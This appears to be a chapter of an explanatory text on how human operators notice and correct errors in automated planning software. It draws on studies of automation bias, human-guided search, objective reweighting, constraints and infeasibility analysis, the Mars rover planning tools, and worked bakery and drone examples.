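Familiarity with AI seems to affect how readily people accept its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The scenario concerned national security, but the participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained military staff.

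Correcting a machine also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants review AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some participants to correct each error they flagged reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If the effect carries over to planning, operators who steer a planner will be more likely to accept wrong plans, because they have to work out a constraint when they object to a plan but can approve it with one click.

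Lapses in vigilance can't explain the mistakes in the flight-planning experiment, because the pilots had only a few short cases and knew they had to make a decision in each. They may have lost some awareness, since several confused the forecast map with the current one, but a pilot with only the sketching tool made the same error. The automatic group's behaviour in Case 3 comes closest to automation bias, because the suggestion became the default once the alternative had failed a test.

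### Whether checking helps on balance

Adding a person can still improve results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse where the AI was better alone and to do better where people were.

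This average can't be applied directly to planners in unanticipated situations, because most of the experiments were about decisions on individual cases rather than plans, and because the operator's main advantage is information that the machine never received. But the pattern still fits the bakery example, where the planner is better than the operator on a normal morning but worse on market day. Combining them helps only if the operator can tell which kind of morning it is.

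We can measure that ability by the share of bad plans that the operator rejects and the share of good plans that they reject by mistake. Suppose that 50 of the bakery's next 1,000 plans are bad, and that the operator rejects 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The operator stops 40 bad plans and about 48 good ones, so more than half of the objections are wrong. Letting the operator reject plans may still be worthwhile if a wrong objection causes a five-minute detour and a missed market means losing the whole delivery. It may not be worthwhile with a less skilled operator or a more reliable planner.

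Field figures rarely separate the two rates. Alaska Airlines tried out Flyways, a program that suggests improvements to flight routes, for six months from mid-2020. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to the trade magazine Aerospace America. They were not approving everything, but the figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions, because rejecting about two-thirds at random would have produced the same result.

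### Making the assumption visible

The most direct way to help the operator notice a wrong plan is to show what the plan depends on. *Human Automation Teaming*, which describes a design for flight-planning software on a pilot's tablet, calls this transparency, meaning that the display gives insight into the reasoning behind a recommendation. The display has to pick out the few model assumptions that matter to the current plan, because nobody would read a complete list with thousands of driving times each morning.

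One way to choose them is by their margins. Say that the bakery's route along the High Street delivers the last bread at 6:48, and the best route that avoids the street delivers it at 6:55. The software can find the second route by banning the street and solving again. The model gives the High Street 4 minutes, so the choice between the routes changes at

4 + (6:55 − 6:48) = 11 minutes

and the bread misses the seven o'clock deadline if the street takes more than 16. A display could then read "High Street: 4 minutes assumed, other route better above 11". The operator who knows about the market now has something to compare that knowledge with.

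This method can help even when the model lacks the relevant concept. The bakery's software does not represent the market, but it does include a driving time that the market makes wrong. In the fog experiment described earlier, the planner could have listed "a photograph from this cell will succeed" among its assumptions, and anyone who had heard about the fog would have seen the conflict. The planner does not have to identify which assumptions are doubtful, only report the ones its plan depends on most.

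However, operators who can see the software's rules may still miss its errors. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder studied software that lists the courses of action an enemy might take, given assumptions about its forces and behaviour. The 18 military participants each had a page setting out the software's fixed rules. In one of three scenarios, the software's list left out every option in which the enemy covered all the approaches, and some participants copied the omission. Operators can use the rules to see why each option is listed, but they still have to work out which options the rules exclude.

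Hayes and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, having people make their own plan before they see the machine's. They report that in the study by Smith, McCoy and Layton, exploring the problem first seemed to reduce the influence of the computer's bad suggestion. This is plausible because sketching made pilots in Layton and colleagues' first case look at the one place where the forecast mattered, and because a person who already has a plan can compare it with the machine's.

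The military study found no such benefit. Hayes and colleagues give the number of people who repeated the software's mistake as three in one place and five in another. Of the five, four had worked out their own options first. However, two of the study's three procedures started that way, so if participants were spread evenly over the procedures, about three of the five would be expected to have done so by chance. The study is too small to show that sketching first does harm.

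The omission did less damage than the poor flight route. In that scenario, the participants' work was on average no worse with the software than without it, and over all scenarios the less experienced participants improved substantially. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of options may be a less dangerous kind of brittleness than a single risky plan. The person still has several usable options and has to add what is missing, whereas the pilots had one route to accept or replace.

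As a related remedy, Layton and colleagues propose that the planner offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather around both to choose. They did not test the idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one that the computer hasn't found. Several plans can also share the same false assumption. If all three of the bakery's suggested routes use the High Street, comparing them won't alert anyone to the market there.

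A more radical change is to support the person's own reasoning from the start. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. They compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots with the information throughout the decision instead of giving them an answer at the end. Pilots with continuous support thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. The first result matters more for unanticipated situations, because the relevant fact is by definition outside the system's model.

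### Planners that ask for help

All these remedies rely on the operator to spot the problem. Designers can instead build the planner to alert the operator when it detects a problem, so that the operator can do something else until then. This would largely remove the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, built a system of this kind for a simulated robot that navigates buildings. They left the robot's navigation software unchanged and trained a second, smaller program to decide at each step whether the robot should continue alone or hand control to an expert. The training rewarded this program for success and penalized it for using the expert. A shortest-path algorithm took the place of the human expert during training.

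The size of the penalty determined how often the robot asked:

| Penalty weight | Share of steps taken by the expert | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 91% |
| 0 | 71% | 96% |

With the middle setting, the expert took fewer than a third of the steps and the robot failed about a fifth as often as it did alone. Igbinedion and Karaman then moved the system to a simulation of a university building unlike those in its training, with a real person as the expert. The robot succeeded less than 10% of the time alone and about 92% of the time when the person steered for 23% of the steps. The expert already knew the building, so the result depends on having somebody available who can solve the problem.

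The system worked in a new building because its inputs contained signs of trouble. The second program received the processed camera image and the position of the goal, so it could learn to recognize the robot's typical difficulties, such as a tight gap between obstacles. A planner can request help at the right moment if the mismatch affects its inputs. The bakery's software has no camera and no feed of road closures, so it cannot detect a closed street.

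A simple rule for asking shows what goes wrong. Let p be the planner's own estimate of the chance that its plan will succeed, v the value of success, and k the cost of interrupting the operator. If the operator can always put things right, the planner should ask when

(1 − p) × v > k

In the fog experiment, the planner's model assigned every photograph a certain chance of success, so p was 1. The left side of the rule is then zero, and the planner never queries the operator, however valuable the photograph and however minor the interruption. The true chance of success in the fog was close to zero, but the rule uses the planner's estimate. The flight planner would not have queried the operator about its eastern route either, because it treated the forecast as certain and the route met every limit.

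The robot's measure of uncertainty has a similar weakness. Igbinedion and Karaman define certainty as the difference between the probabilities that the second program assigns to asking and to carrying on. If it assigns 2% to asking and 98% to carrying on, its certainty is 0.96, even if the corridor ahead is a dead end. This number measures how strongly the program favors one option over the other, and it reflects the robot's actual situation only to the extent that the difficulties resemble those in training.

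Better estimates of uncertainty solve part of the problem. If the flight planner had used a range of possible storm positions, its confidence in the eastern route would have fallen and it could have referred the choice to the pilot. Designers can also run several models side by side and have the planner request help when their predictions differ. But if none of the designers thought of fog, all the models will predict that the photograph will succeed. The planner can also compare its predictions with events, as the self-repairing planners described earlier do, but it will then request help only after the first photograph has failed.

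A planner that requests human review may even make the remaining errors harder to catch. If it flags most of its doubtful plans and the operator finds that the others are nearly always fine, the operator will reasonably learn to assume that unflagged plans are sound. But these include the wrong plans that the planner rated with high confidence, so an operator who relies on the flags will check least carefully the plans for which their own knowledge is most needed.

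## What an operator can change in a planning system

An operator who has noticed the market on the High Street still has to respond, and their options depend on how the designers built the software. If the planner maximises f(x) subject to x ∈ X, the general form used earlier, the operator may be able to change the plan x, the search for it, the objective f, the feasible set X, the goals, or the model behind all of these. They can also set the planner aside. The table lists these options roughly from the shallowest change to the deepest.

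| Lever | What the operator must know | What it can repair | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan by hand | A specific change that would make the plan better | Any departure whose remedy fits into the plan's format | The edit breaks a constraint elsewhere, or the next replan undoes it |
| Guide the search | Which parts of the plan are good and which could improve | Weak search; other faults only together with a hand edit | The operator shuts out better plans |
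| Reweight the objective | How much each quantity matters now | New priorities among quantities already in the objective | The change does nothing, or does too much |
| Add or drop a constraint | A condition that good plans must meet, or one they no longer need to meet | Wrong values, missing variables, some changes in an opponent | No feasible plan remains, or a safety rule disappears |
| Change the goals | What the people in charge now want | Changed goals | The operator cancels something people still need |
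| Change the model | How the world works and how the model describes it | All five kinds of departure, in principle | A hasty error spoils every later plan |
| Take over | How to do the whole job | Any departure, if the job is small enough | Overload, or a struggle between person and machine |

If an operator edits a plan by hand to avoid a street closed for a market, the edit lasts only until the next replan, because the planner's map still shows the street as open. A constraint or a correction to the map stays in force until someone removes it, so later plans avoid the street too. But if the operator forgets to remove it after market day, the planner will keep avoiding a street that is open.

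### Editing the plan and guiding the search

The operator can edit the bakery's route by dragging it from the High Street to Mill Street, without having to enter any information about the market. An edit can also add an action missing from the model, such as carrying the trays on foot, if the software accepts a note to the driver. But the parts of a plan depend on each other. The longer route may make the bread late at the last two shops, and the operator then has to repair the rest of the route too.

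Human-guided search leaves those repairs to the computer. The person freezes some parts of a solution and the computer improves the rest. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *Human-Guided Simple Search*, tried this on delivery routes, and Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009), in *Human-guided search*, survey the project that grew out of it, which covered eight kinds of problem. A session goes like this:

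1. The screen shows one current solution, such as a delivery route.
2. The user gives each element of it (here, each customer) a *mobility*. The computer may move elements with high mobility. It may shift elements with medium mobility only as a side effect of moving others, and it must leave those with low mobility alone.
3. The user starts a search, and the computer looks for better solutions that it can reach from the current one by permitted moves.
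4. The user watches the best score so far and stops the search when progress stalls.
5. The user adopts the result or goes back to an earlier solution, changes the mobilities, and searches again. The user can also move elements by hand.

Suppose the van visits shops A to F in that order and each move swaps two neighbours. The operator freezes C in third place, gives D and E medium mobility, and leaves A, B and F at high mobility. A and B can swap, and F can move ahead of E or of both D and E, but D and E can't swap. That leaves 2 × 3 = 6 of the 720 possible sequences.

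A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a solution that no permitted move improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Klau and colleagues therefore added tabu search, which takes the best available move even if it makes the solution worse, then temporarily blocks reversing that move. Their version blocks the reversal by setting the elements just moved to medium mobility. The user can therefore follow the search through the same colours they use to guide it.

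In the delivery trial, which did not yet use tabu search, the computer worked alone for 90 minutes and a person then guided it for another 90. The resulting routes needed 11.88 vehicles on average, which matched the best results of any single algorithm up to 1999. The computer alone needed 12.06 vehicles after 20 hours. The best known solutions from all sources combined needed 11.5.

A later experiment, first published in *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002), compared ten minutes of guided tabu search with increasingly long unguided runs of the same algorithm. Four students, each with two to four hours of training, worked on two of the problems, each with 20 test cases. In Delivery, they had to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum distance. In Crossing, they rearranged a diagram so that fewer of its lines crossed.

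| Time for the computer alone | Delivery: guided search won / lost | Crossing: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

In Crossing, guided search lost by a wider margin than it won by, on average. People did well at packing rectangles into a strip, where they could see a tightly packed region, freeze it, and have the computer work on the gaps. After the computer had run alone for two hours, users got another 1% closer to the optimum in about 15 minutes, though they knew the score they had to reach. People found protein folding difficult to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive.

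Klau and colleagues argue that users often know more about a problem than they can specify in advance. Their experiments don't test this, because they scored every solution by the objective the computer already had. The results show that people can make up for a slow search, though in Delivery the computer overtook them in most cases with an extra hour of computing. Computers are much faster now, which has probably shortened that lead. Guided search could still help on market day if the operator reroutes the van by hand and freezes that part of the route, so that the solver can't move it back to the High Street.

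In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues describe a test at Mälardalen University in Sweden of a simpler division of labour, in which people drafted whole plans and a solver then improved them. The 16 participants assigned underwater vehicles to tasks that required a camera, a sonar or a chemical sensor, and tried to keep the mission short. The six missions ranged from 10 tasks with two vehicles to 32 tasks with four, and participants had four to ten minutes for each. They planned three missions from scratch. In the other three, they tried to improve a finished plan they were given, which Ameri and colleagues call re-planning although the situation had not changed.

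The solver was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and improves it through random changes and selection. On the smallest missions, it always matched or beat the best human plan, and starting from human plans added nothing. On the largest missions, it did significantly better when it started from human plans than from its own starting points. The gain was clearest in the medium re-planning mission, where people alone and the solver alone did about equally well, but the solver working from human plans cut the median cost from 54,000 to 49,000. On the medium mission planned from scratch, some of the best final plans came from human drafts that broke the rules, for example by leaving out a task.

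In the re-planning missions, the solver alone always started from the same plan and kept ending at the same cost, so people may have helped partly by adding variety. The combination also had more time, since the participants' minutes were added to the solver's running time. Ameri and colleagues think the solver alone would probably have caught up with more computing. As in the earlier project, participants had no information about the mission that the solver lacked.

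### Reweighting the objective

Many planners add up several quantities, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that the bakery's software minimises

cost = minutes + w × litres of fuel

and has three routes to choose from. Route A takes 50 minutes and 6 litres, B takes 60 minutes and 4 litres, and C takes 56 minutes and 5.2 litres. A and B cost the same when 50 + 6w = 60 + 4w, so when w = 5. An operator who wants to save fuel and raises w from 1 to 4 will see no change at all, while going from 4 to 6 switches the van to B. The software never picks the compromise, C, whatever the weight, because either A or B always costs less. An operator who wants C has to ask for it in another way, for example by capping the fuel at 5.5 litres and leaving w at 1.

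An operator also can't account for the market by reweighting, because no combination of minutes and litres represents a closed street. Reweighting is suitable when the objective contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this kind of change during simulated missions in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). One person supervised an uncrewed boat and three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, that had to search an area, track the targets they found and destroy hostile ones. The scheduler assigned tasks much like an auction. Each vehicle selected the tasks that would most improve its own plan and bid the size of the improvement. The highest bidder won each contested task, and the rounds continued until no two vehicles claimed the same task.

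Operators created search tasks, identified targets and approved every weapon launch, but could not command a vehicle directly. They also accepted, rejected or modified the schedules the planner proposed. A button flashed when a new schedule scored at least 5% better than the current one.

The adjustable objective had five parts: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed, and fuel saved. A selected part had a weight of 1 and an unselected one had 0.05, except that destroying targets fell to 0. Thirty participants, mostly students, used one of three versions, ten people to each:

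- **Fixed.** The planner kept its original objective.
- **One at a time.** The operator chose a single part as the top priority.
- **Any combination.** The operator ticked as many parts as they liked, all with equal weight.

Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed, though with ten people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Choosing one priority at a time did help when there was a single clear order. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the order was to find targets, the one-at-a-time group found more than either of the other groups, and the any-combination group found no more than the fixed group.

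The one-at-a-time group also changed the objective more often, about 28 times per mission against 12 for the any-combination group. Three participants destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, and all three were in the one-at-a-time group. Chance alone would put all three in the same group about 9% of the time, so the evidence against the one-at-a-time design is suggestive rather than strong. Clare and colleagues could not establish whether the cause was inexperience, poor training or the design, though they suspect that the constant adjustment made errors more likely.

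The extra controls did not add measurable workload. The groups were busy for a similar share of the mission and rated themselves equally busy. The any-combination group reacted faster than the fixed group to two of four prompts in the changing mission, which suggests they had some attention to spare. They were also better at relabelling unknown targets when intelligence about them arrived. They answered questions about the mission better than the fixed group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

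The results on trust were mixed. The group that could tick any combination rated their own performance and confidence highest, but their overall results showed no measured gain. One participant in that group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." All three groups were about equally satisfied with the planner's schedules.

All the groups, even the one with the fixed objective, found more targets in the changing mission than in the steady one, so reweighting can't explain the improvement. Clare and colleagues suggest that the new orders may have helped by reminding people what they were supposed to do.

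### Adding and dropping constraints

An operator can use a constraint to give the planner knowledge that the objective doesn't represent, as with the ban on taking photographs in the foggy cells. To do this, the operator only needs to know a condition that separates good plans from bad ones.

Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (in Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, 2005) explain why such conditions are often discovered late. Designers may not think of a condition until they see a plan that violates it. The planner's language may be unable to express the condition in general, or the condition may take too many specific forms to list practically. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that planners for domains where this happens should let the operator add specific constraints and request a revised plan.

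Dropping a constraint helps when no plan can satisfy every constraint. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler by Howe and colleagues for the US Air Force's satellite control network, where requests for antenna time could not all be met. The software proposed schedules that broke some constraints, and the user chose which violations to accept and made room for emergencies. To choose well, an operator has to know why each constraint exists. In a bread delivery plan, for example, a late arrival may annoy a shopkeeper, but an overloaded van may cause an accident.

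### When the goals have changed

When a goal changes, as with the shop that rang about a wedding, the model may still be correct and only the objective out of date. Whoever sets the goals then has to communicate the change. The operator may only pass it on, but is more useful when the wording of the new goal needs interpretation.

The changing mission in Clare and colleagues' experiment was of this kind. Orders came as chat messages, and the operators translated them into settings. The third order put tracking all targets closely first, conserving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. Neither adjustable version could express that ranking. One allowed only a single choice, which reduced the other two aims to zero or almost nothing. In the other, an operator who ticked all three aims gave them equal weight. Clare and colleagues suggest letting operators rank the aims in future.

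Even so, these changes were mild. The designers had chosen the five parts because they matched the measures they would use to judge the operators, so existing settings covered most of each new order, though they would not have covered an order to escort a friendly boat into port.

Operators may also pursue goals that nobody gave them. Clare and colleagues summarise an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for uncrewed aircraft and were told to maximise target value and minimise time. The plans scored best on those two measures when people used the version that did not let them adjust the objective. Participants said afterwards that they had applied their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than value and time. They also gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control. We can't tell from the scores whether they planned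 badly or cared about something the instructions had wrongly left out. An organisation that lets operators change the goals has to decide whose view of the goals takes priority.

### Changing the model and taking over

Correcting the model fixes the error at its source. The operator can enter a longer driving time, add a variable for markets or add the missing action of delivering on foot, and the solver can then use the correction wherever it helps. Experts can also supply a model of an opponent. To add delivery on foot, the operator must specify when the driver can walk, how long it takes and how many trays one person can carry. If the operator enters the walking time but forgets the limit on trays, the planner may have one driver deliver the whole load on foot. Singh and colleagues did not let their operators change the model because of this risk.

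An operator can also take manual control, which bypasses the planner's model altogether and may be the only option when the machine malfunctions. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes emergency-response drones whose operators work mostly through screens but can use a hand-held radio controller in an emergency, or for a task the drones can't yet do alone.

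They warn of a tug-of-war when person and machine follow competing plans. They cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software wrongly registered too steep an angle to the airflow and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. That software was a controller rather than a planner, but a planner that keeps replanning can cause the same conflict, so taking over works only if the machine stops acting on its own plan. If the bakery's driver leaves the planned route and the software sends a second van to the shops he seems to have missed, for example, both vans will be in the wrong place.

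### Planning for the Mars rovers

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan, in the same 2005 workshop volume, describe MAPGEN, the software that helped staff write each rover's daily plan. Each Martian day, the ground team had 19.5 hours between receiving the latest data and sending new commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make so that none of its energy or time would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to fit as many requests as possible into a plan that obeyed the flight rules, and defended the plan at an approval meeting.

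MAPGEN gave the operator several of the levers at once:

- **Hand edits.** The operator could drag an activity to another time. The software kept it within the range that the constraints allowed and shifted dependent activities to match.
- **Guidance.** The operator could have the software plan everything, add only selected requests, or place one activity as near as possible to a chosen time.
- **Constraints.** In a separate editor, the operator could enter the scientists' conditions for the day, for instance that measurements of the atmosphere's opacity must be at least 30 minutes apart.
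- **Goals.** The operator could take requests out of the plan and put others in.

Operators rarely used the command to plan everything, although it scheduled close to the maximum number of observations. Its plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting, and they often did poorly on preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which cuts would hurt the science least. Operators preferred to add requests in small groups and inspect the plan as it grew. To keep these steps manageable, the software changed as little of the existing plan as possible.

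The lack of some controls also caused trouble. An operator could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it as near as possible to noon. Operators also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes, much as human-guided search allows, and sometimes to work for a while with a plan that broke a rule. Most of all, they needed explanations. When an activity would not fit, the software could list the conflicting constraints, but there could be hundreds of them. Bresina and colleagues were working on ways to shorten these lists, and two steps typically cut them to a tenth of their length.

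The developers observed a working mission and did not compare its plans with plans made by other means. Their observations are good evidence of which controls operators wanted, but they don't show how much the plans improved.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's general AI model, which can analyse images as well as text. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world that AI had planned. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data, and set the rover's waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover live,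 so people have to make their changes before transmission.

NASA JPL describes this check but mentions no changes to the route, which it says the team created "without the input of human route planners". The only report of changes comes from Anthropic, which developed the model and has an interest in how the demonstration looks. According to its *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers' review led to minor edits. In one place, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

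Anthropic adds that Claude had not seen those ground-level images, but NASA JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Both statements could be true if NASA JPL meant only the orbital images and slope data, though its account doesn't confirm which information the model lacked.

If Anthropic's account is right, the drivers improved the plan with a small manual edit, using information the planner had never received. Nobody has reported what the rover would have done on the original route, so the edit may have prevented a problem or only added a margin of safety. The model already recognised sand ripples from above, but it had no view of these particular ones.

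## How an added constraint produces a different plan

The rover's drivers changed the route themselves. When an operator adds a constraint instead, the solver does the replanning. It searches again with the same objective and model, but over fewer possible plans.

A new hard constraint removes every plan that breaks it from the feasible set X and leaves a smaller set, X′. Every plan in X′ was already in X, so for the planner's score f(x),

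highest f(x) in X′ ≤ highest f(x) in X

An *exact* solver always finds the best plan in the set it searches. Adding a constraint can't add plans to that set, so the new plan can tie with the old one on the planner's objective, f, but can never beat it. The constraint can therefore be justified only by something that f leaves out. If g(x) is how well plan x turns out in the world, the operator is betting that the new plan has a higher g, even though its f is no higher.

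### Two drones and a patch of fog

Suppose that two drones have to photograph two sites, one site each, and the planner minimises the total flying time.

| | To site A | To site B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Drone 2 | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |

There are only two plans. Sending drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B takes 21 minutes, and swapping them takes 27, so the planner picks the first.

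The operator knows there is fog at A. Drone 2's camera works in fog, but drone 1's camera fails there 70% of the time, and each failure takes 20 minutes to fix. The planner's model includes neither fog nor camera failures, so the plan the planner scores at 21 minutes will take 21 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 minutes on average.

The operator forbids drone 1 from going to A. The solver returns the only plan left, which takes 27 minutes. The planner calculates that this is 6 minutes slower than the original plan, but in the fog the new plan is 8 minutes faster on average.

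| | Planner's estimate | Real average with fog | Real time without fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B | 21 | 35 | 21 |
| Drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A | 27 | 27 | 27 |

If the operator is wrong and the sky over A is clear, the constraint wastes 6 minutes. Let p be the probability that there really is fog. The original plan then takes 21 + 14p minutes on average, and the constraint pays when

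21 + 14p > 27, or p > 6/14, which is about 43%

So the operator doesn't have to be certain of fog, or even think it more likely than not. Fog warnings that are right half the time will save an average of one minute each, and warnings that are right nine times out of ten will save an average of 6.6 minutes.

The same reasoning works for other constraints. If a constraint worsens the planner's score by c and avoids an expected loss of L when the operator is right, it is worth adding when the probability p that the operator is right is greater than c/L. The planner can work out c by comparing its old and new scores, so the software could show "this condition adds 6 minutes" as soon as the operator enters it. But L depends on things missing from the model, so the operator has to estimate it, and the answer is sensitive to that estimate. If drone 1's camera failed only 30% of the time in fog,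 L would be 6 minutes, and the constraint would save no time on average even if fog were certain. If each failure caused a loss of 60 minutes, L would be 42, and a 15% chance of fog would be enough to justify the constraint.

With more drones, a constraint also rules out many more plans than a veto does. Five drones can cover five sites in 120 ways, and 24 of those send drone 1 to A. If the operator vetoes one of those 24 and the software excludes only that plan, 23 plans with the same fault remain, and the solver may well return one of them. A constraint that forbids sending drone 1 to A removes all 24 and leaves 96 to search.

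However, the solver will meet the constraint with whichever plan is best according to its model. Suppose a third drone has the same camera as drone 1 and reaches A in 12 minutes and B in 16. Only two of the three drones have to fly. When the operator bans drone 1 from A, the planner sends drone 3 there instead and keeps drone 2 on B, for a total of 23 minutes. Drone 3's camera fails just as often in the fog, so the real average is 37 minutes, 2 minutes longer than if the operator had done nothing. The operator was right to ban drone 1 from A but needed to ban drone 3 from A as well.

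A hard constraint removes plans without changing the scores of those that remain, so the planner still ranks them without accounting for the situation that prompted the constraint. If several of the top plans share a fault, the operator has to remove all of them before the solver returns a good one.

A constraint can also have no effect. If the operator of the original two drones forbids drone 2 from going to A, the planner returns the same 21-minute plan, because drone 2 was going to B anyway. This constraint isn't *binding*, meaning that it doesn't limit the solution. It can still cause problems later if the operator adds other constraints.

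### Hard bans and penalties

The operator could instead use a soft constraint, which adds a penalty of w minutes if drone 1 goes to A but doesn't forbid it. The planner then compares 21 + w with 27, so the plan changes only if w exceeds 6. With a penalty of 5, the operator gets the old plan back and may conclude that the software did not apply the penalty.

The right penalty is the expected loss that the planner doesn't account for, which here is 14p. An operator who is 50% sure of the fog should enter 7, which changes the plan, while one who is 30% sure should enter 4.2, which doesn't. The 43% threshold gives the same decisions, but now the planner makes the comparison.

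A penalty lets the planner adapt when circumstances change. Suppose a headwind makes drone 2 take 25 minutes to reach A instead of 13, so that swapping the drones now takes 39 minutes. Under the hard ban, the planner has to accept this, although sending drone 1 into the fog would take only 35 on average. With a penalty of 14, the planner compares 35 with 39 and sends drone 1 to A. A hard constraint acts like a penalty that no saving can outweigh, so it suits conditions that nobody would trade for a few minutes, such as keeping drones out of the approach to an airport.

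Penalties are harder to get right, though, because the operator has to express the problem in the units of the objective, and "the camera will probably fail" doesn't translate directly into minutes. An operator who wants to be sure that drone 1 stays away from A will find the hard constraint easier to use and check.

### When no plan is left

Now suppose the operator hears that drone 2's camera is faulty and bans drone 2 from A as well, without lifting the ban on drone 1. The problem becomes infeasible, because a drone still has to photograph A. The software can report that no plan exists, but the operator needs to know why.

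*Why is my model infeasible* (2010) explains that infeasibility comes from a conflict among two or more constraints, so no single constraint, not even the newest, is the cause. The operator can't fix the problem by changing the weights in the objective, because the objective doesn't affect feasibility.

Software can narrow down the conflict by looking for an *irreducible infeasible set*. This is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, but that could if any one of them were dropped. A simple way to find such a set is called a deletion filter. The two-drone problem has five constraints:

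- Some drone photographs A.
- Some drone photographs B.
- Each drone visits at most one site.
- Drone 1 stays away from A.
- Drone 2 stays away from A.

The filter removes one constraint at a time and checks whether the others still conflict. If they do, the constraint wasn't needed for the conflict, and the filter leaves it out permanently. If they don't, the filter puts it back. Without the requirement to photograph A, a plan exists, since drone 2 can photograph B, so the filter restores that requirement. Without the requirement to photograph B, there is still no way to photograph A, so the filter discards that requirement. It discards the limit of one site per drone for the same reason. Removing either ban would allow a drone to photograph A, so both bans stay. The conflict consists of the two bans and the requirement to photograph A.

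Some solver messages are less informative. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver*, part of the manual for a commercial package, says that the solver's preliminary check can detect infeasibility but identifies only the constraint or limit that triggered it. In the drone problem, such a message might mention only the ban on drone 2. The operator could then lift that ban and send drone 2 to A despite its broken camera, when it might have been better to risk flying drone 1 in the fog.

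According to the manual, a problem can contain more than one irreducible infeasible set. If the operator had banned both drones from B as well, lifting a ban at A would resolve only one of the two conflicts, and the software would still find no plan.

Algorithms can find the conflict, but they can't fully interpret it. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis in an Infeasible Linear Program* explicitly leaves the explanation to people or to artificially intelligent assistants. The documentation for SCIP, another optimisation solver, lists three possible reasons for infeasibility: the input data contain an error, the formulation is wrong, or the problem has no solution by construction. Any of these could apply to the drones. The fog report may be for a different site. The operator may have meant to ban drone 2 only until someone replaced its camera. Or perhaps neither drone can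 photograph A this morning, in which case the planner has given the right answer.

Much of the research on these methods was meant for people building models. *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*, for example, presents its filtering routines as an aid to formulating very large models, and argues that formulating them correctly had become a bigger obstacle than solving them. Operators face the same difficulty with less time and less knowledge of the model. The conflict may also involve many more than three constraints, as Mars rover planners found.

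Dropping any constraint in the conflicting set resolves that conflict, but the consequences differ greatly. Lifting the ban on drone 1 accepts a 70% chance of a failed photograph. Dropping the requirement to photograph A cancels half of the mission, much like leaving out the people at Abyss in the hurricane evacuation. If the software chose automatically, by minimizing total flying time, it would drop the requirement. Drone 2 would photograph B and drone 1 would stay at home, for a total of 11 minutes, which is far shorter than any plan that photographs both A and B.

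### Fifty missions and twenty aircraft

In the two-drone problem, the constraint worsens the plan by 6 minutes out of 21 because there is only one alternative. A larger problem usually has many plans with nearly the same score, so a constraint may worsen the plan very little.

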